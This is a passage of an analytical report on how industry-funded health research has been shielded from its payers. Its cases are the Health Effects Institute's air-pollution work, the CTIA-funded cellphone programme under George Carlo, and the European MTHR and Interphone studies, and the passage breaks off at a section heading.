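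In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these studies to set its first limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across and small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Critics said that smoking, inactivity or other differences between cities might explain the deaths, and they wanted the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), industry representatives, members of Congress and other scientists pressed the EPA, which then pressed Harvard and the Cancer Society. In April 1997 a Harvard dean wrote to Greenbaum to offer the Institute the data and ask for an independent reanalysis, and the Cancer Society followed.

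#### How the Institute set it up

The board appointed a panel of nine experts to supervise the work. It excluded anyone affiliated with the original studies but did not automatically exclude people who had taken a public position on the new limits. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of this kind of evidence. Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The panel checked them for conflicts on both sides, such as research meant to support a position on the limits, close collaboration with the original researchers, or authorship of the EPA's scientific review. It chose a mainly Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

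A signed memorandum set the terms for using the data. The original researchers kept ownership. Krewski's team worked on a secure computer system and agreed to return or destroy its copies at the end. The Institute could show the new analyses to its reviewers under confidentiality agreements. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments with the final report, but they took no part in the reanalysis. An advisory board with members from industry, government, universities and campaign groups commented on the analysis plan, which the Institute also presented for public comment.

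#### What the team tested

The team first audited a sample of the records and repeated the published calculations. It then changed the assumptions to see whether the link between pollution and death would disappear. The results below are for fine particles. A relative risk of 1.28 means 28 per cent more deaths in the most polluted city than in the least polluted.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeat the Six Cities calculation | 1.28, against 1.26 in the original |
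| Repeat the Cancer Society calculation | 1.18, against 1.17 in the original |
| Add personal factors such as exercise and marital status | No material change |
| Compare groups by education | Stronger link among people who had not finished high school |
| Rebuild the Cancer Society pollution data from historical records | Essentially the same result |
| Let pollution change over time (Six Cities) | Much weaker link, still statistically significant |
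| Add features of each city (Cancer Society) | Mostly no change, but population change and sulphur dioxide weakened the link |
| Allow for similarities between nearby cities (Cancer Society) | Weaker link |

The last test concerned a problem the original researchers had not modelled. Neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and death rates, so 154 cities provide less independent information than 154 unrelated places would. Ignoring this can distort both the estimate and its margin of error. The team tried several corrections, and all of them reduced the estimate somewhat. It left a full interpretation of the pattern to later research.

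The result for sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, was the most awkward for the EPA. The gas was linked with deaths even after the team adjusted for fine particles, and the link between fine particles and deaths shrank when the team adjusted for the gas. Krewski's team concluded that more than one pollutant in city air might be responsible. A special panel of the Review Committee agreed, but cautioned that the correction for nearby cities may have been too strong for pollutants like fine particles, which spread across whole regions.

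Overall, the reanalysis upheld the original findings. Industry representatives had attacked those studies, and companies paid half the Institute's core budget, so the result is good evidence that the industry did not control the outcome. It is weaker evidence that the EPA, the other funder, did not control it, because the EPA had based a major regulation on the same studies and presumably hoped they would be upheld. The presence of critics on the panel and the prominence of the sulphur dioxide result give some reassurance about the EPA's influence.

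Harvard and the Cancer Society also seem to have trusted the Institute. They gave it complete access to data they had not made public, even though carmakers helped fund the Institute.

### Objections to the model

#### The payers help to set the agenda

The funders suggest topics, comment on draft calls and have extensive input into the five-year plan, which they also use to decide whether to renew their funding. The Health Effects Institute says in its strategic plan that it has broadened its scope partly to respond to their concerns. The Institute replies that it also consults universities, other government bodies and campaign groups, and that its committees make the final choice. This reply is partly fair, since a committee that can refuse a funder's suggestion is much better than one that a lawyer can bypass. But the staff need the plan to appeal to both funders, so a subject that neither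 wants to pay for is unlikely to be studied.

#### The work is slow

The Institute's programme on oil and gas is the clearest example. The Institute set up a committee on shale drilling and similar methods in 2015, started the programme in 2019 and awarded its first research grants in 2022. It published the first research reports in December 2025, and drilling continued throughout those ten years.

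Part of the delay comes from the safeguards, since a second committee cannot review a study until the researchers have finished it. The Institute can start quickly. It called for studies of air pollution and Covid-19 two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, but one of the resulting reports came out only in October 2025 and another was still under review that December. Researchers can publish in journals or brief officials without waiting for the Institute's report. Some researchers in the oil and gas programme briefed industry and state officials who were deciding how far wells should be from homes. But officials who act on a briefing do not have the Review Committee's commentary, which is much of what the Institute offers.

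#### Oil companies pay for research on oil and gas

HEI Energy's *Sponsors* page lists the programme's funders as the EPA, ConocoPhillips, Halliburton, ExxonMobil and the Hillman Foundation. According to the page, research is selected, overseen and reviewed independently of them. The programme has its own research and review committees.

Some of its first results were unfavorable to the oil industry. The Health Effects Institute's annual report for 2025 describes a study in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado which found that oil and gas activity was the dominant source of air pollution around the study sites. A study in Pennsylvania found small increases in barium and strontium in some drinking water, linked to leaks or spills. Another result, more favorable to the industry, suggested that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps to limit harmful exposure.

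The choice of questions is more open to doubt. The first round of studies measured people's exposure to pollution and noise, and did not test whether people near wells were ill more often. The same was true of most of the projects that tobacco executives chose at the Center for Indoor Air Research. Starting this way makes scientific sense, because researchers need to know who was exposed to what before they can study the effects on health. An openly appointed committee, not industry executives, also chose the programme's studies. The doubt would grow if the programme never went on to study illness. It currently plans to fill remaining gaps in research on oil and gas and to extend the work to other forms of energy, starting with ways to compare their risks and benefits.

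### Money and politics since 2025

The Institute began 2025 with a new president, Elena Craft, and a board chaired by Richard Meserve, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The EPA's core grants fell to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, from $4.3 million the year before. Industry gave $5.3 million, but the accounts do not separate carmakers from other companies, so an outsider cannot tell how close the core programme still was to an equal split between the EPA and carmakers. EPA contracts for the energy programme more than doubled, to $5.1 million. The Institute spent $2.5 million more than it received, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million, from $10.6 million two years earlier.

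In September 2025 the EPA awarded the Institute $15 million over five years towards its 2025 to 2030 plan, according to HigherGov, a site that republishes federal award records. The equivalent grant for 2000 to 2005 was $18.75 million, so after inflation the EPA's contribution has probably fallen by more than half. The money comes from the EPA's Office of Air and Radiation, which writes the agency's air pollution rules. The record lists the grant under three of the administration's goals: clean air, "American energy dominance" and American car jobs.

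The award is notable because the EPA was cutting similar work elsewhere. EDGI's *Burning Down the EPA* (2025), by a group critical of the administration, reports a proposal to cut the agency's 2026 budget by 54.4 per cent. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* describes university grants that the agency ended midway, including one on how heat and air pollution together affect children. Wittenberg's *RFK Jr. Wants More Air Pollution Research, But EPA Shut Down Its Lab* (2025) reports that the agency also closed its own laboratory for studying how air pollution affects people. The EPA also withdrew from a contract with the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisers, for a report on the combined effects of pollution and other health threats. NYU Law's *Environmental Groups Probe EPA's Abrupt Halt to Scientific Report on Cumulative Impacts* (2026)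 says that the EPA gave no public explanation, and environmental groups requested the agency's records in May 2026.

So the Institute kept its government funding, but the EPA's interests had changed. Wittenberg also reported that the EPA had moved to rewrite its rules to allow more emissions. The agency and the carmakers may now prefer the same answer about whether current exhaust limits are too loose, or prefer that no one study the question. The case for having two funders is weakest when their interests align.

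Nothing published so far suggests that the Institute has softened its results. In February 2025 it published a study finding that national limits on exhaust had probably reduced harm to newborns, while short-term local measures against congestion seemed to have done little. But the researchers on that project, and on the first oil and gas reports, won their grants before the EPA changed course. Their findings are therefore evidence of how the Institute reviews and publishes research under the new politics, but provide little evidence of how it chooses questions.

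The new calls for proposals will be better evidence. One of the first under the 2025 plan is for studies of how far health researchers can rely on pollution data from satellites. This work is useful and neither payer has much reason to object to it, but a single call cannot establish a pattern. The EPA's award provides for about one call a year until 2030, each leading to four to eight studies. According to its *Announcements* page for November 2026, the Health Effects Institute was inviting applications for an award for early-career researchers and had just released two more reports on oil, gas and groundwater.

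## Independence without accountability: the American cellphone research programme, 1993 to 2001

The Health Effects Institute divides its decisions among a board, two committees and two payers with different interests. In the 1990s the American mobile phone industry used a simpler structure for its research programme, with one payer and, in practice, one man in charge. The payer gave up much of its control over the research, but nobody else gained the authority to ask how the programme was spending $28 million.

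### How the programme began

In 1993 a Florida man claimed in a lawsuit that a mobile phone had caused his wife's brain cancer, and the case drew national attention. Phones give off radio waves at up to 0.6 watts, right beside the head. Unlike X-rays, these waves cannot strip electrons from atoms, and a phone is too weak to heat tissue enough to harm it. Researchers did not know whether years of weak exposure could do harm in some other way. The question mattered more as the number of American subscribers grew from 16 million in 1994 to about 110 million in 2001.

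CTIA, the trade association for network operators and phone makers, discussed research with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees radiation from electronic products. The FDA proposed a joint programme. According to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2001), a federal audit and the fullest independent account of the affair, CTIA declined mainly because it feared that government involvement would slow the work. CTIA instead pledged $25 million over five years to a new body of its own, the Scientific Advisory Group on Cellular Telephone Research.

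Accounts of the refusal differ. In RCR Wireless News' *Carlo calls cooperative effort 'conflict of interest'*, the programme's former head recalled an FDA official writing that the agency could not be both collaborator and regulator. An FDA spokeswoman denied that the agency had considered a joint plan and then rejected it. The auditors' version is more convincing because it came from CTIA's own officials after they had come to think that the FDA's involvement would be useful.

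CTIA's president, Thomas Wheeler, picked George Carlo to run the group. Carlo was an epidemiologist with a law degree who had worked for the chlorine industry on the dangers of dioxin. He had no background in radio waves and relied heavily on a specialist, Arthur Guy. A board of outside scientists, coordinated through Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, reviewed the group's work.

The group took eighteen months and spent $2 million to publish a research agenda covering studies of phone users, animals and cell cultures, and ways to measure radiation. Carlo defended the delay in RCR Wireless News' *GROUP STUDYING HANDSET SAFETY RELEASES RESEARCH OUTLINE PLANS*, arguing that if research had begun without proper peer review, people could have dismissed it as flawed from the start.

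### The 1994 audit and the blind trust

CTIA at first paid the group month by month. This was an extreme form of the renewal threat, because CTIA could stop paying within weeks of an unwelcome result. The GAO pointed out in 1994 that the arrangement could raise doubts about the research. It also concluded that regulators would need assurances of objectivity if they wanted to use the results.

GAO's *Telecommunications* (1994) therefore recommended that the FDA and the EPA, in coordination with the Federal Communications Commission, work with the group to protect its independence, for example by helping to select proposals and review results. The FDA replied that it would review the research once it was complete and would gladly help oversee it if the industry asked. An EPA representative joined the committee that reviewed proposals, and the group's chairman reported that he had set up regular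 day-long working sessions with the agencies. GAO then marked its recommendation as implemented.

Six years later the auditors found that no federal agency had ever had a role in overseeing the research. FDA officials told them that the programme was a private organisation outside the agency's control, and that it rarely asked for advice and did not always follow the advice it got. The meetings took place, but they gave the agencies no power to change anything.

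In 1995 the group became Wireless Technology Research (WTR), a non-profit organisation that CTIA financed but did not run. Carlo chaired its three-person board and managed the programme day to day, and he did not report directly to CTIA or anyone else.

CTIA collected money from its members and paid it into what the trade press called a blind trust. WTR described it as a "one-way, deposit-only escrow fund" that guaranteed non-interference, but it protected only money already deposited. If CTIA had paid in $5 million and a study then found tumours in rats, CTIA could not have taken the money back, but it could have delayed the next payment. To protect the whole programme this way, CTIA would have had to deposit all $25 million at the start.

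RCR Wireless News' *TRUE GOALS OF WTR QUESTIONED BY INDUSTRY* reported in 1996 that WTR was short of cash and behind on its payments to scientists. Eight manufacturers had withheld their contributions for the year because they were concerned about how CTIA and WTR were running the research. They paid after CTIA warned that they could lose their exhibitors' privileges at its annual conference. Some of them also objected that CTIA was spending health money on publicity. In RCR Wireless News' *RESEARCH FUND MAY FALL $4M SHORT OF GOAL*, a spokesman for phone maker Motorola defended that spending as perfectly appropriate.

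The trust did not ensure that all the money went to research. In the 1996 financial year, some of it paid Carlo's legal costs in a lawsuit over phones and health. Carlo said he had objected and been promised that it would not happen again.

### The cancelled measurement programme

In the clearest case of interference, CTIA directed WTR in 1996 to stop a programme to measure how much radio energy a phone user's body absorbs. WTR had planned a system that manufacturers could use to certify that their phones stayed within safety limits. CTIA stopped the work because several manufacturers were doing something similar. Carlo cancelled two large contracts, although he said he would have preferred to continue.

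Even if CTIA was right about the overlap, some overlap would have been useful, because an independent body measures exposure partly to check the manufacturers' own figures. The decision should also have been WTR's. In 2001 the GAO found that the industry still had no uniform procedure for testing phones, which made results vary significantly more than they would have with one. Nobody can say whether WTR would have solved this problem, but exposure measurement clearly still needed work.

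CTIA also asked WTR to study whether phones interfered with heart pacemakers, and this turned out better. WTR had earlier refused to do so because the work would distract it from cancer and other health risks, but it agreed after CTIA's request and encouragement from government agencies. According to Carlo's article *WTR* in RCR Wireless News, researchers identified the problem and worked out a response within two and a half years. A payer's suggestion can improve a research programme, as long as the intermediary is free to refuse it.

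### Four years with little laboratory work

By March 1997 WTR had spent about $15 million, and little or no laboratory research on biological effects had begun. Carlo said in Gregson's *CARLO* (1997) that WTR first had to build proper exposure systems. A rat in an ordinary radio-wave experiment absorbs energy throughout its body, while a person on the phone absorbs it mainly in the head. In RCR Wireless News' *WTR DISPUTES ARTICLE*, his reply to the paper's criticism the year before, Carlo argued that experiments without suitable equipment would give unreliable results, which could suggest a false danger or miss a real one.

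This was a good scientific argument, and uneven heating later became an issue in interpreting one of WTR's own findings, but it does not explain where the money went. The contract for the exposure systems was worth $1.5 million, and WTR had spent only $900,000 of it. Specialists had also criticised the animal system at a scientific meeting in 1996. An outside commentator in RCR Wireless News' *EXAMINATION OF WTR'S OBJECTIVES SHOULD BE PART OF ASSESSMENT* was more sympathetic, noting that extensive quality control and peer review had made the programme very expensive. He presumed that CTIA had wanted to respond to public concern and protect itself against lawsuits, goals that he said "have no clear benchmark", which made it hard to say whether WTR was late.

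Nobody had settled what the remaining $10 million would pay for. CTIA said Carlo had told it the money would cover all the planned studies, including experiments that exposed rats for their whole lives, but Carlo said the lifetime experiments could cost another $8 million to $10 million. The FDA considered those experiments the highest priority, but the Harvard reviewers wanted him to drop animal work and do more epidemiology, the study of disease in human populations. In RCR Wireless News' *WTR WILL NOT CUT CORNERS ON STUDY*, Carlo had earlier argued for 90-day animal experiments before two-year ones. By the end of 1997 he had given up on both and planned to expose rats for two hours.

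Some manufacturers wanted the research to succeed, because they believed that their phones were safe and that good studies would protect them in court. They were among the programme's angriest critics. Ronald Petersen, who managed radiation safety at the equipment maker Lucent, said of the project in 1996 that "the emperor has no clothes". He also warned that if the programme failed, people would compare the industry with tobacco even if phones turned out to be harmless.

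The programme was, however, useful to CTIA even before it produced results. In March 1996 Wheeler wrote to manufacturers that the programme had "defused calls for government programs" and allowed the industry to reassure customers that phones were safe. His letter is the most damaging document in the case because it shows that CTIA could gain from a programme that had hardly started and so had found nothing. It does not show that Wheeler wanted the research to be slow.

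### Who obstructed whom

Carlo and Wheeler each blamed the other's side for the programme's troubles. According to Carlo, the trouble began when CTIA put pressure on him over the measurement programme. It got worse when people who believed that phones had made them ill sued WTR as well as the companies. WTR's scientists refused to continue unless someone promised to cover their costs if they were sued, but Wheeler did not want the phone companies to take on an unlimited liability. Carlo said that the argument delayed the programme by a year. He also said that Wheeler had at first wanted to use research money for litigation but had backed down.

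Carlo made further accusations in a book he wrote with the journalist Martin Schram, which Gregson described in *Carlo book points finger at CTIA, Wheeler* (2000). According to the book, Wheeler proposed in April 1996 to move the programme into CTIA's own foundation, where it would be easier to protect Carlo from lawsuits. Carlo saw this as an attempt to take control and refused. Wheeler dropped the idea and later found a way to insure him. The book also alleges that CTIA spent $6 million of its members' research contributions on other things, but does not document where the money went.

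CTIA replied that it had set up WTR as an independent body and that Carlo had been responsible for choosing the agenda, the studies and the scientists. It said it had paid the full $25 million, plus nearly $3 million for work on other subjects. Wheeler complained in a 1999 memo that Carlo had not shared his results with the industry, but Carlo and Schram listed occasions when they said he had.

The last dispute is odd, because a firewall would normally stop the payer from seeing results early. By his own account, Carlo telephoned Wheeler when he found worrying results in early 1999, then spoke to CTIA's board without discussing them because Wheeler had assured him that he did not need to. Whichever man was right about what Carlo had told the industry, both seem to have assumed that the payer should be told of results privately.

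The evidence supports CTIA on the total paid. The GAO found that WTR spent about $28 million, including about $25 million for research into health effects. Reports from the time support Carlo on the late payments and cancelled contracts. Both accounts can be true, since CTIA could have paid in full but late, and could have left most decisions to Carlo while overruling him on one. Carlo's account also changed as the relationship soured. In his 1996 letter he wrote that the industry had "absolutely no control" over the programme and praised Wheeler's skill in collecting money for it. A year later he was describing industry interference.

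Neither account explains why $28 million bought so little research. Detailed financial records might have, but RCR Wireless News reported in *CONTROVERSY FOLLOWS WTR TO THE END* (1999) that both organisations refused to release WTR's financial audits. CTIA said that every audit so far had come back clean, and Carlo said that an audit committee had approved all the spending. Both statements may be true, but an audit of this kind mainly checks whether the books are in order, not whether the money was spent on the right things.

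### Peer reviewers without power

The Harvard board was best placed to notice that something was wrong, and it did. On 15 July 1997 the Harvard centre sent Carlo a six-page letter that included the board's views. According to RCR Wireless News' *HARVARD PEER BOARD FRUSTRATED WITH WTR*, the letter acknowledged some early achievements and the disruption from lawsuits and funding problems, but criticised Carlo for appearing to give in to political and industry pressure, taking important steps without consulting the board, and not disclosing WTR's work and finances. It also said that WTR had raised expectations without matching them with "meaningful funding of original research".

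The board said it was not comfortable with new projects until someone had settled who would fund and manage them. But its role was advisory, so it could not replace the manager, freeze the budget or compel WTR to publish its accounts. Wheeler said he had not heard of the letter until a reporter told him about it. Carlo said that the message "was not for me. It was for the industry", which had not provided enough money for the agenda he had published. He remained in charge for almost two more years.

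An ordinary board might also have asked how much time Carlo was giving to WTR. His consultancy, which shared staff and premises with WTR, was setting up a research programme on breast implants with $1.3 million from the implant maker Dow Corning. Carlo said he was only minimally involved. Having a second client was not improper, but nobody had the authority to decide whether the arrangement was good for WTR.

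Carlo later told the GAO that WTR should have been more open about its work and finances. He maintained that many outside experts had shaped the agenda, and that the programme's purpose went beyond funding studies to tracking research elsewhere and looking for ways to reduce any risk. Asher Sheppard, a member of the peer review board, wrote in a letter published in RCR Wireless News as *Consultant not Motorola's man as Carlo charges in book* (2001) that WTR had "disastrously underachieved".

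It is fairer to say that WTR underachieved than that it failed. In 1996 it published a study of about 250,000 phone customers, which found similar death rates among people who used handheld phones and people who used car phones, whose antennas are further from the head. Many scientists and officials told the GAO that some of the research was useful, but they questioned the choice of projects and how little research the money had produced.

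### The announcement of May 1999

In May 1999, as the funding ran out, Carlo announced that WTR's results did not call for any public health measures, but that preliminary findings from two studies needed follow-up. One study had found *micronuclei*, small, separate pieces of genetic material that form when chromosomes are damaged, in human blood cells exposed to phone radiation. Scientists often treat micronuclei as a warning sign of cancer. The other study compared people with and without brain tumours, and Carlo said it had found a statistically significant risk of one rare type of tumour.

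The researchers on the tumour study had not finished their analysis, and the study had not gone through full peer review. Its principal researcher disagreed with Carlo's interpretation. *Potential Hazards of Cellular Phone Radiation* (Wisz, 2002) summarises the FDA's reasons for caution. The study found no significant link overall between phones and gliomas, a group of brain tumours. When the researchers looked at twenty types of glioma separately, they found a link for only one. If twenty independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64 per cent. The risk also fell as people's total hours on the phone increased, the opposite of what one would expect if phones caused the tumour.

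The micronuclei were harder to dismiss, but they appeared only after 24 hours of continuous exposure, and heat alone might have produced them. The same team's other tests for genetic damage were negative.

Carlo told the GAO that he had not waited for publication because it was important to report a possible threat to public health quickly. That is a respectable reason, since even a small risk could have meant many cases among tens of millions of users. But he could have announced that a study was under way and let its principal researcher describe the result. An intermediary that speaks for its researchers before they have finished can distort their work much as a company can, even if the distortion is against the company's interests.

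The announcement is strong evidence that CTIA did not control what WTR published. CTIA had spent six years reassuring customers, and the head of its own programme went on television to raise doubts. The announcement also shows that the interests of an intermediary's staff deserve attention, as well as the payer's. The head of any programme whose money is about to run out has a reason to find that more research is needed. Carlo thought it would have been logical for him to continue working for CTIA, and he had hoped to monitor the health of phone users. This does not show that he exaggerated the findings to get more work, but no one at WTR was responsible for checking, before the announcement, whether the evidence supported it.

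### The agreement of June 2000

In June 2000, CTIA signed a cooperative research and development agreement with the FDA, the regulator it had turned down in 1993. Such agreements are a standard type of contract between a federal agency and a private partner. CTIA officials told the GAO they had learned from their experience with WTR that the FDA's involvement would add accountability and scientific credibility.

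The agreement covered only follow-up of the two findings and an assessment of what further research might be needed. The FDA recommended kinds of study, ranked the proposals and reviewed the results. CTIA paid for everything, including the FDA's costs, and had the final say on which proposals to fund. It also held the contracts with researchers and declined to publish them, but promised to release their main provisions. *CRADA comes under attack* (Gregson, 2000) quotes a clause that placed the studies themselves outside the agreement, under separate contracts.

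This was not a funding intermediary, because the payer still chose. Carlo called it "a blatant conflict of interest". John Phillips, a former chairman of the Canadian wireless association, warned colleagues that it would produce "huge cynicism". Motorola's spokesman replied that critics had mistaken a narrow piece of follow-up work for a new research programme.

The early signs were more encouraging than the terms of the contract. CTIA's first request for proposals, in September 2000, used the FDA's recommendations unchanged. FDA panels discussed the research needs in open meetings, and CTIA and the FDA expected the research contracts to give researchers control of their data and provide for journal publication. However, the FDA had not decided whether to publish its advice on individual proposals. If it kept that advice secret, CTIA could overrule it without outsiders knowing. The GAO recommended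 that the FDA report publicly on how far CTIA was following its advice, and later recorded that the FDA had done so on its website.

Publishing the advice did not widen the research agenda. At the first open meeting, one scientist estimated that all the cell, animal and human studies under discussion could cost $10 million, according to RCR Wireless News' *Initial CRADA meeting calls for extensive research*. The agreement included no lifetime animal experiments, which the FDA had called the top priority three years earlier. Motorola said it was sponsoring such experiments elsewhere. The FDA nominated the question for study by the National Toxicology Program, a government body, which began planning its own animal studies in 2000. By 2012 the government had committed $25.6 million to those studies, nearly as much as WTR had cost in total.

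### What the follow-up studies found

Ray Tice, who had led the original micronucleus experiment, repeated it with his team at the same laboratory in North Carolina, using petri dishes instead of test tubes. The effect largely did not appear, RCR Wireless News reported in *Cell phones (mostly) get clean bill of health* (2004). Animal experiments overseas did not find it either.

The repeat did not fully explain the first result. Critics had suspected that the radiation had created small hot spots in the test tubes, but Tice's new work suggested that these were not the likely cause. He added that this did not rule out heat as the cause. An FDA scientist conceded that the agency did not know what had caused the original micronuclei. Carlo objected that changing the containers made the study a "manipulation" and not a replication. His objection was fair, since a strict replication keeps the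 original conditions, but if phone radiation damages chromosomes in people's blood, the effect should not depend on the shape of the containers used in the laboratory.

CTIA followed up the second finding less directly. Instead of funding a new study of brain tumours, it paid about $900,000 for work on how best to measure people's exposure to phone radiation, according to RCR Wireless News' *CTIA contracts for health research*. Better measurement would help later studies of tumours, but it could not show whether phones cause them. The final version of WTR's own tumour study, published in 2000, and a National Cancer Institute study the next year both found no association between phones and brain tumours, but neither provided much evidence about long-term use. Larger studies, including the international Interphone study, came later.

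FDA's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* page states that researchers have completed all the studies under the agreement and found no association between phone radiation and harm to health. This finding is narrower than it sounds, because only the genetic studies were designed to detect an effect. The agreement also funded a 2008 National Academy of Sciences report, which listed questions that still needed research, including the exposure of children and pregnant women. The list was useful and somewhat inconvenient for the industry, but CTIA had not committed to paying for the research.

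Most of the industry's later money went through neither kind of arrangement. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2012) reports that the Mobile Manufacturers Forum, an association largely of phone makers, had provided about $46 million for research on radio waves since 2000. The US National Institutes of Health spent about $35 million on phones and health between 2001 and 2011.

### The two designs compared

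| Decision | Wireless Technology Research | FDA agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Carlo, with outside advice, though CTIA stopped one project | FDA, within a narrow scope agreed with CTIA |
| Choice of researchers | Carlo | CTIA, on the FDA's advice |
| Study design | WTR and its researchers, with peer review | Researchers, following FDA recommendations in CTIA's call |
| Access to data | WTR could see and announce unfinished results | Researchers were to own and control their data |
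| Publication | Researchers in journals, but Carlo could speak first | Researchers in journals, under contracts with CTIA |
| Renewal | CTIA | CTIA |
| Outside checks | Advisory board without power, unpublished audits | Open meetings, FDA review and public reports, but private contracts |

On paper, WTR was much more independent of its funder than the FDA programme was. The FDA agreement let CTIA reject any researcher it disliked, and scientists who wanted a contract would have known that. Yet the small task set out in the agreement was completed, and outsiders could compare the FDA's advice with what CTIA did. Comparing the two programmes is not entirely fair to WTR, since repeating one experiment is far easier than building a research field, and the FDA programme did not face the same fight over indemnity. The comparison also does not show what CTIA would have done if the FDA had recommended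 something expensive or threatening.

WTR partly supports the premise that an intermediary can take decisions away from the funder. CTIA could not choose the scientists or prevent the 1999 announcement, but it did stop the measurement programme, and its control over the timing of payments affected everything else. The blind trust did little about either problem.

The premise that outsiders can check the arrangement held up much worse. For most of the programme, outsiders could not see the accounts. They also had trouble learning whether Carlo or CTIA had made a given decision, so an outsider in 1997 had no good way to tell whether the programme was independent but struggling or whether the industry was deliberately slowing it down.

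Even perfect checking of this kind would not have been enough, because it would have shown only whether the payer had really lost control. An honest inspector could have confirmed that Carlo made most of the decisions himself without knowing whether he made them well. *Accountability*, the duty to explain decisions and spending to someone who can act on the explanation, is a separate requirement from independence. CTIA could have provided it without taking back any control over the science, for example by giving the Harvard board the power to replace the manager and requiring WTR to publish what it spent on each project.

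## Rules that keep the payer away from results: European mobile phone studies

Phone companies also helped to pay for two large research efforts that began in Europe around 2000. One was a British programme they funded jointly with the government. The other was Interphone, an international study of brain tumours coordinated by the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC. Interphone's rules barred the companies from seeing any results until a few days before publication, whereas the manager of the American programme had telephoned the trade association about worrying results before he made them public.

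### The British programme

In 2000 an expert group under Sir William Stewart advised the British government on whether mobile phones and their masts could harm health. The group found that earlier research had been underfunded and that some of the results in the news were unreliable. It recommended a substantial research programme, funded jointly by the phone companies and the public sector and run by a "demonstrably independent" panel. The Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research Programme (MTHR) began in 2001. Government and industry each paid half of its first £7.36 million budget, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament.

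An independent committee set the research priorities and chose and managed the projects. Stewart was its first chairman, and some members of his expert group joined him. The group had recommended, as a precaution, that future phone signals should not pulse around 16 times a second, so he was not an obvious ally of the companies.

The payers kept two smaller roles. They received progress reports twice a year, according to Hansard (2003). A company could do little with the news that a team had recruited 300 volunteers, but early findings would give it months to prepare a reply. The payers could also add money for particular work. The MTHR Programme's *Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research Programme Report 2012* (2013) puts total funding at about £13.6 million, of which about £12 million was core funding, still in roughly equal shares. Government departments and companies gave the other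 £1.6 million for research outside the committee's priorities. This seems to have let a payer add a subject to the agenda, but the work did not bypass the independent committee, as the tobacco industry's special projects did.

The equal split may have given little protection, since both payers could have preferred the same answer. The police and other emergency services used a radio system called TETRA, which worried some officers who carried it. The government therefore had its own reason to hope radio waves were harmless.

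### What the 31 projects found

Over 11 years MTHR funded 31 projects, which led to almost 60 papers in peer-reviewed journals. It also put a final report on every completed project on its website, so a team could not hide a result by not submitting it to a journal. Early on, the committee commissioned standard equipment for exposing volunteers to phone and mast signals, and it made sure that biologists had help from radio engineers. These steps dealt with the problem that had held up Wireless Technology Research, the American programme.

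Nearly all the results were reassuring. One team compared almost 1,400 young children with cancer to four times as many without it, and found no link between cancer and how near their mothers had lived to a mast during pregnancy. A study of about 800 people with leukaemia found no link between the disease and regular phone use. At the University of Essex, Elaine Fox's team tested 180 people, some of whom believed that electromagnetic fields made them ill. The volunteers had to judge in six trials whether a TETRA mast signal was on. Five people got all six right, and about three would be expected to do so by guessing. The signal made no difference to symptoms, either in the people who believed the fields made them ill or in the others.

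These results suited both payers, so the researchers' methods matter. In the TETRA experiments, neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew when the signal was real, so their expectations could have had little effect on the results. The cancer studies were weaker because few people had used mobile phones for very long, and the committee acknowledged that none of its studies could properly investigate long-term use.

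The committee did not try to prolong its work. When the programme closed in 2012, the committee saw no need for more research in the areas its last report covered, though it identified gaps elsewhere. The Department of Health took over later research on behalf of the funders, including COSMOS, a long-term study that MTHR had helped to start.

### Interphone's firewall

Interphone began in 2000 in 13 countries. Researchers interviewed people aged 30 to 59 who had tumours, and similar people who did not, and compared how much the two groups had used mobile phones. This design, a *case-control study*, suits rare diseases because researchers can start with people who are already ill, but it relies on participants' memories. The main analysis covered 2,708 people with gliomas and 2,409 with meningiomas, which are usually benign.

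Two trade associations, the Mobile Manufacturers Forum and the GSM Association, gave money to the International Union Against Cancer (UICC), which passed it on to the researchers. IARC's *Funding* page sets out four provisions to protect the study's independence.

| Provision | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Industry money only adds to funds from the European Union and national bodies | Companies ending the study by withdrawing | Companies paying some teams directly |
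| The union oversees the science that the money supports and manages the money | Companies attaching instructions to payments | How well the union does this |
| The study group alone decides on analyses, interpretation and publication | Companies dropping or rewording a result | Disagreement within the group |
| Funders see no results before publication, though they may be told up to seven days ahead, in confidence | Companies asking for changes or delay | Companies preparing their publicity |

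Seven days' notice is enough time to write a press release but normally too little to change a paper that a journal is about to print. The last provision also treats the companies like other interested parties, because consumer groups could receive the same notice.

The union had a narrower job than the British committee, which received money for a broad subject and decided which projects to fund. The companies gave the union money for Interphone, which IARC had already judged feasible after a preliminary study in 1998 and 1999. The companies could therefore choose which study to support, but not what the researchers did with the money. The union only partly met the strict definition of a funding intermediary, because it shielded the research from the companies but did not select it.

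### Following the money

IARC's *Interphone study reports on mobile phone use and brain cancer risk* (2010) puts total funding at about €19.2 million. Industry contributed €5.5 million, or 29 per cent.

| Source and route | € million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, through the union | 3.5 | 18% |
| Industry, mostly by indirect routes such as taxes and fees | About 1.5 | 8% |
| Industry, directly to researchers in Canada and France | 0.5 | 3% |
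| European Commission | 3.74 | 19% |
| National and local funders | 9.9 | 52% |

The union therefore handled 64 per cent of the industry's money, half from each trade association. The other €2 million reached the researchers in other ways. Researchers probably had less reason to worry about the renewal of funding that came through taxes than of voluntary payments. The direct payments in Canada and France had the least protection. IARC says the contracts preserved the study's independence, but no separate body stood between the companies and the researchers.

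The British teams had additional funders. The Institute of Cancer Research's *Brain Tumour and Mobile Phone Study Reports* (2010) lists five phone operators that funded the University of Leeds under contract. Both teams also received money from MTHR, about half of which came from industry. IARC's breakdown does not show how it counted the MTHR money, so the 29 per cent is best read as approximate.

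Even so, the companies had much less financial power over Interphone than CTIA had over the American programme. Interphone would have lost less than a fifth of its budget if both trade associations had stopped paying, while Wireless Technology Research would have had to close without CTIA's money.

### The 2010 results and the argument over them

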